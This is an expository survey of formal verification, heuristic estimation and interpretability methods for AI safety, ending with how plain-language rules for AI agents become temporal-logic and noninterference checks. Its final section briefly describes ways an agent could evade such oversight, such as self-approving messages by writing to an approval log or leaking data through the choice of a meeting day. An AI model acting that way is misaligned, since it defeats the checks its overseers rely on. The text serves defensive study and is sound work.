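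The tightness of the bound also indicates how well an explanation fits a network. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, which is closer to the truth for some of the 151 networks than for others. With the same method and proof length, the networks that fit this description better got tighter bounds. A proof has to allow for the most damaging values of whatever the explanation leaves out, as does the guarantee that Hadad and colleagues require of a circuit.

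This is good evidence that understanding shortens proofs, at least for this task. There is less evidence that looking for short proofs produces understanding. The researchers knew the mechanism before they wrote the proofs, and they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

### Structureless errors

The gap between 99.92% and 70.2% comes mostly from worst-case assumptions, which could become a serious problem in larger networks. For example, the attention weights come from multiplying four matrices, which are tables of numbers. In the product, the pattern for the size of a number is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so dropping all the other patterns changes little. Simplifying each of the four matrices before multiplying them would take less computation, but each simplification leaves a small error, and the proof has to allow for these errors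 combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the bound on accuracy useless.

Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors. Suppose a calculation contains a hundred errors, each either +1 or −1. If they are independent, their sum will typically be about 10 in size, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless somebody can show that they cancel. Adding up all the errors would show this, but the proof was meant to avoid that long calculation. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across a network's layers. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

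### Estimates that need not be proofs

The organisation that funded the Max-of-K work, the Alignment Research Center, had already proposed estimates of this kind. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a habit of mathematicians. When people know nothing about how two quantities are related, they can treat them as independent and use

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

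as a first guess, which they revise if somebody points out a connection.

The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in that range is prime with probability 0.0785. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about 0.0785² × 1,000,000 ≈ 6,160 twin pairs. But they are related, because a prime x is almost always odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the chance, because if x is not a multiple of 3, the probability that x + 2 is one rises from a third to a half. All the known corrections together multiply the estimate by about 1.32, which gives roughly 8,140, compared with the true number of 8,169.

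This calculation proves nothing about twin primes, and the same reasoning can fail completely. Applied to pairs x and x + 1, it also predicts about 6,160 prime pairs below a million, and infinitely many in all. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate uncertainty due to chance, which the estimate allows for, from uncertainty about relationships that nobody has noticed yet, which it leaves out.

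They propose to formalise this reasoning with a heuristic estimator. It would take a statement and any number of arguments and always return a best guess, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a proof that settles the statement. They list six properties the estimator should have. For instance, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, repeating an argument should not change the estimate, and it should accept proofs as arguments. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

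They left off the list the attractive property that every valid argument brings the estimate closer to the truth, because some valid arguments make it worse. In the twin prime example, someone who learns only that x + 2 must be odd will raise the estimate from 6,160 to about 12,320, which is further from the true count of 8,169. An inspector who relied on such estimates would have to worry about which arguments were missing, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever else anyone discovers.

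### Counting surprise

An estimate without a proof needs some other test of whether it rests on a real explanation. One candidate is surprise accounting, which the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* demonstrates on very small networks. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of calling a single coin toss correctly. A network that answered a thousand yes-or-no questions correctly by luck would be as surprising as a thousand heads in a row, or 1,000 bits. An explanation should reduce this figure, but any unlikely facts that it relies on count as well:

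$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}.$$

On this definition, people fully understand a network when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it, which measures how strongly training singled it out from the alternatives.

The smallest example has ten weights. It reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and reports the position of the smaller one, with about one error in 13,000. Its answer depends on whether $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$ is positive or negative. The coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ are always positive, but their values depend on which of six regions contains the pair of inputs. In four regions the network is right as long as a particular coefficient is the larger one. In the other two they have to be almost equal. The surprise of the explanation comes to about 40 bits:

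- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of four weights is greater or less than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions;
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two regions, which holds to about one part in 2¹¹ in each.

Almost no surprise remains, because the explanation predicts the error rate the researchers measured. They consider 40 bits a plausible figure for the optimisation too, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. This comparison is the weak part of the method, because they argue for the optimisation figure rather than measuring it.

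Surprise accounting penalises brute force, as proof length does. Checking every region works for this network, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In a deep network, the checks would soon take more bits than the weights.

The researchers believe they more or less understand a 32-weight network that finds the second-largest of three numbers. They have not reached that understanding of a 432-weight network that does the same task for ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what several of its neurons do: one approximately holds the maximum of all the numbers so far except the most recent, and others hold the maximum of all but one of the numbers. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's neurons have many connections that fit no such description, and the researchers could not use what they knew to estimate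 its accuracy well. The Max-of-K transformers have 8,320 weights each, so size alone does not explain the difficulty.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

All of this assumes that an explanation exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect somebody to find out why. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits (here, networks of logic gates).

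A circuit is reversible if each of its gates sends different inputs to different outputs. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that turns strings of $3n$ bits into strings of $3n$ bits. $C$ has the property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros produces an output that ends in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is an algorithm $V$, running in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size), which receives $C$ and a string of advice $\pi$, such that

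1. for every $C$ with property $P$, some $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ gives $V(C, \pi) = 1$, and
2. for 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, no such $\pi$ exists.

Property $P$ is the outrageous coincidence. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of all the strings, each of these inputs has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of producing an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. The probability that none of them does is roughly

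$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

With $n = 10$ there are about a million such inputs, and about 1,024 of them should produce a suitable output. The probability that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, the circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns every zero at the end into a one, and the advice string is meant to convey reasons of this kind.

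The conjecture uses the figure of 99% because a perfect test is unlikely to exist. If $V$ had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. Roughly, NP = coNP would mean that whenever a search through exponentially many cases would find nothing, there is a short proof of that fact. The weaker version lets $V$ accept some circuits that have a suggestive structure but lack the property.

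An earlier version of the conjecture concerned circuits that always output 1. It failed because $V$ could ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs, and because many random circuits give the same output every time. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the current wording may also have a specification gap. The post *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025) shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

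The Center connects the conjecture to neural networks by analogy. A trained network performs far better than a random one, which is also too unlikely to be an accident, so the Center expects the network's structure to explain its performance. The Center says it might stop believing that networks are explainable in this sense, and change its research, if the conjecture proved false. Even if the conjecture is true, such an explanation might not help a human reader. The Center expects explanations to be in a formal language, for an algorithm to use, and perhaps as large and incomprehensible as the network. An inspector could learn from them how often a system will do something dangerous without learning why in terms a person could follow.

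### Competing with random samples

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more practical standard. Researchers usually estimate how often a network does something by running it on random inputs and counting. *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, under which every network has a short explanation that lets an algorithm make estimates at least as accurate as sampling in the same amount of computing time. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term the Center has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones.

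An explanation could satisfy the first wording of the principle simply by including the answer. The revised wording requires good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network, so one memorised answer is no longer enough.

This approach is useful in practice for estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a detector classes an output as catastrophic exactly when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analyst can see from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas finding a single catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

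The Alignment Research Center has since met the standard for several kinds of random problem. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers three, including the number of solutions to random logic puzzles. The main result on neural networks came in May 2026, when Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated the average output of networks with random weights without running them, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

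A single neuron shows how this is possible. If its input $z$ follows the standard bell curve and it outputs $z$ when positive and 0 otherwise, its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a whole network, the inputs to later layers don't exactly follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore track cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Including higher cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but the calculation slower.

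For a network with $n$ neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs only $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided that the network is wide enough for its depth, the required error is small enough and the neurons compute polynomials. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 ordinary neurons, the method beat sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. It did even better on rare events. Using about as much computation as sampling needs for $N$ inputs, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%, even though sampling would probably find no cases of events that rare.

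These are counts of arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise it for hardware. A more important limitation is that the networks have random weights. Training can make particular higher cumulants important, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. The Center compares its result to part of the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, from random networks to trained ones, to be much harder.

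The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the Center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which it has to identify a network's structure and use it, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". There is also a theoretical obstacle, since most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it does on each input. If a network's structure could be hidden in its weights in the same way, studying them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. The Center therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms, which an inspector who receives only the finished weights could not do.

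### Whether any of this can scale

Dougherty, who no longer tries to prove AI systems correct, calls the Max-of-K paper "approximately a negative result". He considers it the last real chance to verify neural networks formally in the time available. It contributed important ideas, but its proofs barely got below cubic complexity on a toy problem in toy transformers, and anything similar for a leading model would take too much computation. He now regards applying formal methods to the trained network itself as a "nonstarter".

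Dougherty is slightly wrong about how the computation grows. He takes it to be nearly cubic in the width of the network, but the paper's cubic proof is cubic in the number of possible tokens. That growth alone would not rule out larger models. With 100,000 tokens and sequences of 1,000, the paper's formula gives about 10²¹ operations, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. But the formula applies only to a network with one attention layer and a task as simple as finding a maximum. For a deep network that writes text, nobody has an explanation to base the proof on or an exact statement of what the right output is, and structureless errors would build up over many more layers. Dougherty's conclusion therefore seems right for current language models, though mainly for these reasons.

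Gross and colleagues were more hopeful. They proposed trying larger networks with more kinds of components, and suggested that typical-case estimates might solve the problem of structureless errors. The results on random networks give some support to the second idea, but nobody has yet shown that it works for a trained language model.

Large interpretability teams have become less interested in complete explanations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months, partly because full understanding has proved difficult. Another reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the team sees a more urgent need for tools that monitor what happens inside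 them. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Cammarata is more optimistic. His working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of a well-known image model, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. If he is right, explanations of large networks may be much easier to find than most people assumed. The explanations would still have to fit together well enough to support a proof or an estimate. Knowing what several of the neurons do was not enough for that in the network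 with 432 weights.

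## Writing definitions of agents and networks in a proof assistant

Most definitions of agents and of network internals exist only on paper. A few projects have written such definitions in a proof assistant, and what their proofs establish depends on what each project defined and assumed.

### Programs that replace themselves

Suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file, but can install new versions of itself. Its designers could make it require a proof, before each update, that the new version will never overwrite the file either. The proof would have to cover the new version's own update mechanism, which may be different. To verify the first version, the designers then need the general principle that if there is a proof that an update will never overwrite the file, it never will.

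No consistent proof system of any useful strength can prove this principle about itself. For the false statement 0 = 1, the principle becomes "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", which means that 0 = 1 is not provable and the system is therefore consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, got round this with an extra assumption. They worked in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). Kumar and others had already defined a copy of HOL inside HOL4 and proved that every theorem of the copy is true in all its models, the mathematical structures that satisfy its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinity so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot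 prove it exists. They used it to build a model in which the copy's statements mean the same as they do in HOL4 itself, so every theorem of the copy is true.

The update can't use the same assumption to trust its own successor, because each use of the principle needs a stronger assumption than the last. Fallenstein and Kumar solved this by counting. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let LCA(t) mean that there are t such cardinals, each larger than the one before. They proved that

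$$\text{if HOL proves } \forall t.\,(\mathrm{LCA}(t) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(t,v)), \text{ then } \forall t.\,(\mathrm{LCA}(t+1) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(t,v)).$$

A version that must stay safe for t + 1 updates needs a successor that stays safe for t updates. The extra cardinal and the completed update cancel out, so every later version can use the same rule.

This work does not define safety. It uses "safe" as a placeholder for any statement about two numbers, and the paper's concrete example is "v is not t + 1". The code contains no agent or operating system. Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. MIRI wanted to learn where the practical difficulties lie, and its *New paper* (2015) reports that the pair met several that were not obvious from the earlier theory. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which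 lets one definition apply to many types of object.

Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, designed an agent for Botworld, a simulated world whose robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. One part of the agent, the suggester, proposes an action and a proof that it is no worse than a default action. A simple verifier checks the proof and takes the default if the proof fails. They defined Botworld in HOL and proved part of the agent's correctness. Kumar estimated that a complete self-improving agent would take another four person-years, on top of more than 25 for the underlying tools, some of which were still research projects. Sewell, Myreen and colleagues (2023), in *Cakes That Bake Cakes*, later described a verified way for programs in CakeML, the language the project used, to run code they generate at runtime. But Kumar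 and Fallenstein also called proofs about AI premature, because nobody had clearly specified what to prove.

### Beliefs and goals

Jensen, in *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*, starts from a language that already has an exact notion of belief. GOAL is a programming language for agents whose code refers to beliefs and goals, and Jensen encoded its logic in Isabelle/HOL. An agent's mental state is a pair (Σ, Γ), where Σ is a list of statements it believes and Γ a list of statements it wants to make true. The beliefs must be consistent, and each goal must be logically possible and not already follow from the beliefs. Believing φ (written B φ) and having φ as a goal (G φ) then mean

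$$B\,\varphi:\ \Sigma \models \varphi \qquad\qquad G\,\varphi:\ \Sigma \not\models \varphi \ \text{ and } \ \gamma \models \varphi \text{ for some } \gamma \in \Gamma,$$

where ⊨ means "logically implies". This has an odd consequence. An agent that wants to collect a block usually also has the goal "collect the block or break a window", because the first statement implies the second. That does no harm in a correctness proof, but an inspector who searched the agent's goals for broken windows would get a false alarm.

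Jensen defines an agent as the set of all histories its program allows from a given starting state. Each history alternates between mental states and actions, and Jensen assumes that every action will always be scheduled again later.

In the example Jensen verified, an agent starts in a delivery area with the goal of collecting a block. It can go to a room with a block, move next to the block, pick it up, return, and put it down. Jensen supplies axioms for what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. One axiom is that if the agent believes it is in the delivery area and holding a block, then after putting the block down it believes it has collected the block. Jensen proves that, from the starting state, the agent always comes to believe it has collected the block.

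The proof has five steps, one for each action. At the start, going to the room is the only action whose conditions hold. This action must eventually run, and the other actions do nothing until it does. Its axiom then implies that the agent believes it is in the room. The remaining steps work the same way.

The theorem concerns only the agent's beliefs. If the gripper slipped on a robot running this program, the robot would put down nothing and still believe it had collected the block, because the model contains no block. Jensen also assumes that only the agent's own actions change its mental state, so no sensor can correct it. The logic covers a single agent and has no variables, so it cannot directly express statements about "every block". Jensen simplified the original GOAL program and did not formalise the translation from program code into the logic.

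Before using the axioms about actions, Jensen requires a user to prove that some way of updating beliefs satisfies all of them at once. Otherwise the axioms might contradict one another, in which case the user could prove anything about the agent.

### Preferences in Lean

Many definitions of agents, including the causal ones, presuppose a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent has one if its preferences satisfy a few axioms, and Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, encoded their theorem in Lean. The preferences are between lotteries, which assign a probability to each of finitely many outcomes. The theorem provides a utility function such that the agent considers lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility as q.

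One constructs the utility function by giving the best outcome utility 1 and the worst 0. In Li's example, these are holidays in Paris and in a remote village. If the agent is indifferent between Rome and a gamble with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village, then Rome has utility 0.7.

Li assumes four things about the preferences. The agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences are transitive, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change which is better (independence). The fourth axiom, continuity, rules out sudden jumps, and Li's version of it contains a mistake. It applies whenever p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r, and it requires some gamble between p and r, with a chance of p strictly between 0 and 1, that is strictly better than q. Let p and q both be a certain trip to Paris, and let r be the village. The axiom then requires a gamble between Paris and the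 village to be better than Paris for certain. But mixing both sides of p ≻ r with p gives, by independence,

$$p = \alpha p + (1-\alpha)p \;\succ\; \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$$

for every α between 0 and 1, so no such gamble exists.

An agent with any strict preference therefore violates the printed axioms. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies them, and a utility function that is 0 everywhere describes that agent. The textbook theorem is unaffected, because the usual axiom applies only when p ≻ q ≻ r. The theorem is also true of every agent that satisfies the printed axioms, so Lean correctly accepted a proof. Li writes that preferences based on a utility function passed a check of all the axioms, but the printed proof covers only independence, and the same check on continuity would have failed.

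Li builds a definition of an aligned AI on these axioms. As printed, the only AI that satisfies it is indifferent between everything, catastrophes included. Correcting the continuity axiom would still leave two problems:

- **Safety.** For every lottery that risks a catastrophe, there must be a lottery q with q ≽ p, where p is the risky one. Li explains this as the AI preferring some other lottery. But p ≽ p always holds, so the condition excludes nothing.
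- **Deference.** The AI should follow clear human preferences, but the code has p and q the wrong way round. If humans rank a cure above a plague and have transitive preferences, the AI must consider the plague at least as good as the cure.

Li wrote these definitions in Lean, which makes it easy to show where they are wrong. Nobody could refute the sentence "the AI avoids catastrophic outcomes" in the same way.

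### Assuming the conclusion

A definition can also include the very property that people want to prove. In Lean, a structure is a type of object with several named parts, called fields, and a field can hold a proof. Here is a simplified example:

```
structure SafeSystem where
  harm : Nat → Nat
  bounded : ∀ t : Nat, harm t ≤ 10

theorem stays_safe (s : SafeSystem) :
    ∀ t : Nat, s.harm t ≤ 10 := s.bounded
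```

Here `harm t` is the harm that the system does at step t, and `bounded` is a proof that this never exceeds 10. Lean accepts the theorem, but its proof only looks up the `bounded` field. The theorem applies to a particular program only once somebody describes that program as a `SafeSystem`, which requires proving the bound for that program. No such proof exists for a program that does t units of harm at step t.

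In Li's treatment of safe exploration, in which an AI learns by trial and error without taking dangerous actions, a field called `safety_guarantee` contains a proof that every action the AI might take is safe enough. Li describes the field as a theorem that proves safety, but the paper does not construct any policy that has it. The only lemma in that part of the code looks up a different field, about rational preferences. The text also mentions a verified limit on regret (how much worse the AI does than it could have done), but the printed code does not contain one.

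For learning from human preferences, Li uses an axiom that is false, and Lean accepts axioms without proof. Under this axiom, if a reward model fits a non-empty set of comparisons that do not directly contradict one another, its preferences are complete and transitive. But the printed code lets a user give a reward model any preference relation. A relation that ranks one lottery above another and compares nothing else fits a dataset containing only that comparison, but it is not complete. This counterexample contradicts the axiom, so anyone who uses the axiom can prove any statement in Lean. If Li had fixed the preferences to follow expected utility, a short proof could have replaced the axiom.

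Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so a careful reader would soon notice this axiom. Fields like `bounded` do not appear in that list, so the reader has to find them in the definitions.

### Joining a network to the rest of a system

An assumed property is useful if another tool can establish it for a particular system. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called Vehicle that does this for neural networks. In the paper's example, a network must keep a car on the road in a crosswind.

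The car's state consists of its sideways position p, its sideways velocity v, the wind speed w and the latest sensor reading s. At each step the wind changes by d, and the new reading is off by e′. With a prime for each new value, the car follows the rules

$$w' = w + d,\qquad p' = p + v + w',\qquad s' = p' + e',\qquad v' = v + c(s', s),$$

where c is the controller. The wind changes by at most 1 per step and readings are off by at most 0.25. The car is on the road while p is between −3 and 3. The network has to satisfy one condition, for all readings x and y between −3.25 and 3.25:

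$$|c(x,y) + 2x - y| < 1.25.$$

This is enough to keep the car on the road forever. Suppose that p + v + w is between −2 and 2 at some step, as it is if the car starts at rest in the middle of the road with no wind. The next position is p + v + w + d, which must be between −3 and 3. And because v + w′ = p′ − p,

$$p' + v' + w' = c(s',s) + 2p' - p = \big[c(s',s) + 2s' - s\big] - 2e' + e,$$

where e is the error in the previous reading. The part in brackets is less than 1.25 in size and the errors add at most 0.75, so the total is again between −2 and 2. By induction, the car never leaves the road.

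Daggitt and colleagues divide the work into three parts. The proof assistant Agda checks that any controller that meets the condition keeps the car on the road. The network verifier Marabou searches for readings at which this particular network breaks the condition. The third part translates the condition for Marabou, because the network's inputs are not in the same units as the readings. The range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625, and the condition becomes two searches, one for inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$ at which $16x_0 - 8x_1 + c$ is at most 2.75 and another for inputs at which it is at least 5.25. Vehicle produces these searches automatically, so nobody has to write or read conditions on numbers that mean nothing to them.

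If the developers retrain the network, they can keep the first proof and repeat only the search. A proof about the network itself would be infeasible in Agda, so the network stays outside it. Vehicle records a hash (a short fingerprint) of the network file and checks that the file has not changed. Agda's checker therefore does not confirm the condition on the network, and anyone who relies on the result also has to trust Marabou and Vehicle's translation. The open problems that Daggitt and colleagues list include stronger checks on the verifier's answers and rounding in computer arithmetic.

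The example is also unusually convenient because a known formula, y − 2x, would itself keep the car on the road. The condition requires the network to stay within 1.25 of that formula's value, but people often use a neural network because they have no such formula.

### Networks defined in Lean

When a verifier examines an exported copy of a network, the copy may differ from the network that runs. For example, if the copy handles the edges of an image differently, it can receive a valid certificate of robustness that does not apply to the original. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent such mismatches by defining networks in Lean itself. Each network is a graph of basic operations, and the same graph is used to run the network, train it and prove things about it. The dimensions of every table of numbers are part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers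 do not fit together.

One of their theorems is about backpropagation, which training uses to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the result. They proved that it gives the true derivative for any graph that calculates with exact real numbers, assuming each basic operation has a correct derivative rule.

George and colleagues also built tools that compute bounds on a network's output over a range of inputs. The simplest replaces each number with an interval. If x is between 0 and 1, it bounds x − x between −1 and 1, because it doesn't track that both are the same x. This bound is correct but loose, and the looseness builds up from layer to layer. On 30 benchmark problems about a network for handwritten digits, intervals proved none of the required properties. A tighter method that tracks some of these connections proved 6, and an outside solver found bounds that seemed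 to settle 13. George and colleagues do not count the solver's results as proved until Lean has checked them.

The theorems are about exact numbers, but real networks round at every step. Lean's kernel cannot reason about the computer's built-in arithmetic, so George and colleagues wrote their own model of 32-bit arithmetic in Lean and proved that its core operations round correctly as long as no number becomes too large to represent. One stage of a search for a safe controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in Python. The check on the 30 benchmark problems used the fast built-in arithmetic instead, so those six results depend on more than the kernel. The work also assumes that code for graphics processors, which run most large networks, is correct.

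*Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2025) formalises older network designs. TorchLean can express the parts of a modern language model, but its proofs about particular trained networks deal with small networks and with properties, such as robustness, that already had mathematical definitions.

None of these projects encodes the causal definitions of an agent, an intention or deception. Jensen's mental states come closest to agency, but they apply to programs in which the programmer writes down the beliefs and goals, whereas someone inspecting a trained network has to find out whether it has any. Sahbane and colleagues' definition of deception would be practical to try first, because their games are finite and an ordinary program can already check every case. Someone would have to define causal models and interventions in the proof assistant, and could then test the definition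 on awkward cases such as the navigation system that ignores tolls.

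## Turning a plain rule about an AI agent into a checkable one

Companies usually write the rules for their AI agents in ordinary language, for example that an agent must not send customer data outside the company without approval. Someone would have to make several decisions before checking a log of the agent's actions against this rule, even though most people would say they understand it.

### From a sentence to a formula

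A trace is the record of an agent's actions and other relevant events, in order. Here is a short one:

1. The agent reads a customer's account.
2. It asks a manager to approve sending the summary s to the accountant a, who works for another firm.
3. The manager approves.
4. The agent sends s to a.

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with a few added operators for time. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it for reasoning about programs in 1977. In temporal logic the rule could become

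$$\mathbf{G}\;\forall m\,\forall r\;\big[\,\mathrm{send}(m,r)\wedge \mathrm{customer}(m)\wedge \mathrm{outside}(r)\;\rightarrow\;\mathbf{O}\;\mathrm{approve}(m,r)\,\big].$$

**G** means "at every step of the trace", and **O**, short for "once", means "at this step or an earlier one". The formula means that, at every step, if the agent sends a message m containing customer data to a recipient r outside the company, somebody has already approved sending m to r.

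The trace above satisfies the formula because the agent sends something only at step 4, after the approval at step 3. If those steps were swapped, the formula would fail at the send. A short program can check this by keeping a list of approved pairs and looking it up before every send. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, surveys the languages and methods for checking traces while a system runs. Such checks suit the customer-data rule because an agent breaks it at a definite step, so software can block the message. They are less suited to a rule that the agent must eventually answer every customer, because no unfinished trace can break that rule while the agent could still answer later.

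The formula is exact about time and about little else. Whoever writes it still has to settle at least seven questions that the sentence left open:

- What is customer data? "Forty customers in Leeds left last month" names nobody, but it comes from customer records.
- Does a paraphrase count? A search for copied text would miss "the bakery on Mill Street is behind with its payments". *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) offers one way round this, which is to label the agent's working memory as soon as it reads protected data. If customer(m) covers everything the agent writes after that point, it catches every paraphrase, but the agent then needs approval to order lunch.
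- Who is outside? A contractor may have a company email address. And if the agent runs on another firm's language model, it sends data outside the company every time it reads a record.
- What is sending? An agent that searches the web for a customer's name has also transmitted it.
- Who can approve? The formula requires an approval but doesn't mention who gave it, so an agent that can write to the approval log could approve its own messages.
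- What does an approval cover? If the agent corrects one figure after the manager has read the draft, the result may or may not still be the same m.
- Does approval expire? With **O** it never does. A version that lets a manager withdraw approval would replace the last part with $\neg\mathrm{revoke}(m,r)\;\mathbf{S}\;\mathrm{approve}(m,r)$, where **S** means "since": somebody approved, and nobody has revoked the approval since then. A thirty-day limit would also require clock times in the trace.

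Even if each question had only two answers, they would give 128 different rules, all of them reasonable readings of the same sentence.

### Why "nothing leaks" takes two runs

Suppose the agent never mentions customers to outsiders. A supplier proposes a meeting, and the agent answers "Tuesday" if a certain customer is in debt and "Wednesday" otherwise. A supplier who knows this pattern learns whether the customer is in debt, though neither answer contains customer data.

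The usual definition of "nothing leaks" is noninterference, which *Wanilla* (2025), a tool for analysing web programs, states roughly as

$$i_1 =_L i_2 \;\Rightarrow\; S(i_1) =_L S(i_2).$$

Here S is the system, $i_1$ and $i_2$ are two possible inputs, and $=_L$ means "looks the same to an outsider". If two situations differ only in the customer records, outsiders must receive the same messages in both. The agent with the meeting habit fails this requirement because changing the record changes its answer.

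This condition compares two runs, and no condition on single runs can replace it. Suppose there were a test for single traces that all of a system's traces pass exactly when the system leaks nothing. An agent that always answers "Tuesday" leaks nothing, so the traces (debt, Tuesday) and (no debt, Tuesday) both pass. An agent that always answers "Wednesday" also leaks nothing, so (debt, Wednesday) and (no debt, Wednesday) pass too. But the agent that reveals the debt produces only (debt, Tuesday) and (no debt, Wednesday), which both pass, so the test misses the leak.

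Formally, an ordinary property is a set of traces, while noninterference is a hyperproperty, which *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) defines as a set of sets of traces. The paper also deals with a subtler leak, in which an outsider learns something from whether another event happens at all. For example, an agent that answers the supplier only when the customer is in debt reveals whether there is a debt by answering or staying silent. Some versions of noninterference permit this leak and others forbid it, so a company that wants to require that "nothing leaks" has to choose between them.

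An inspector cannot establish from the log of one run, however detailed, that an agent keeps secrets. The inspector can run the agent twice with the same requests but different customer records. If the agent's random choices were the same both times and outsiders receive different messages, the agent is leaking information about the records. Matching messages are evidence about that pair of records only.

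A rule about single runs can still guarantee noninterference if it forbids more than necessary. If an agent sends nothing outside after it first reads customer data, whatever it sent earlier cannot depend on that data, as long as the agent had no other source for it. Labelling the agent's memory works on this principle. Noninterference also forbids approved reports, which the original rule allows, because their contents depend on customer records. A usable version has to make an exception for approved messages, which brings back the questions of who approves them and how long approval lasts.

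### Translating company policies

Several research groups now use language models to translate written policies into formal rules for agents. This is easiest when the policy already refers to things a computer can read. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of an in-car assistant that must close all windows open more than 20% when it switches on the air conditioning. The formal rule combines a tool that reads the window positions, a pattern that selects the right fields, the comparison "> 20", and an action for each match. When the windows are open 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, the software outputs an instruction to close the first two.

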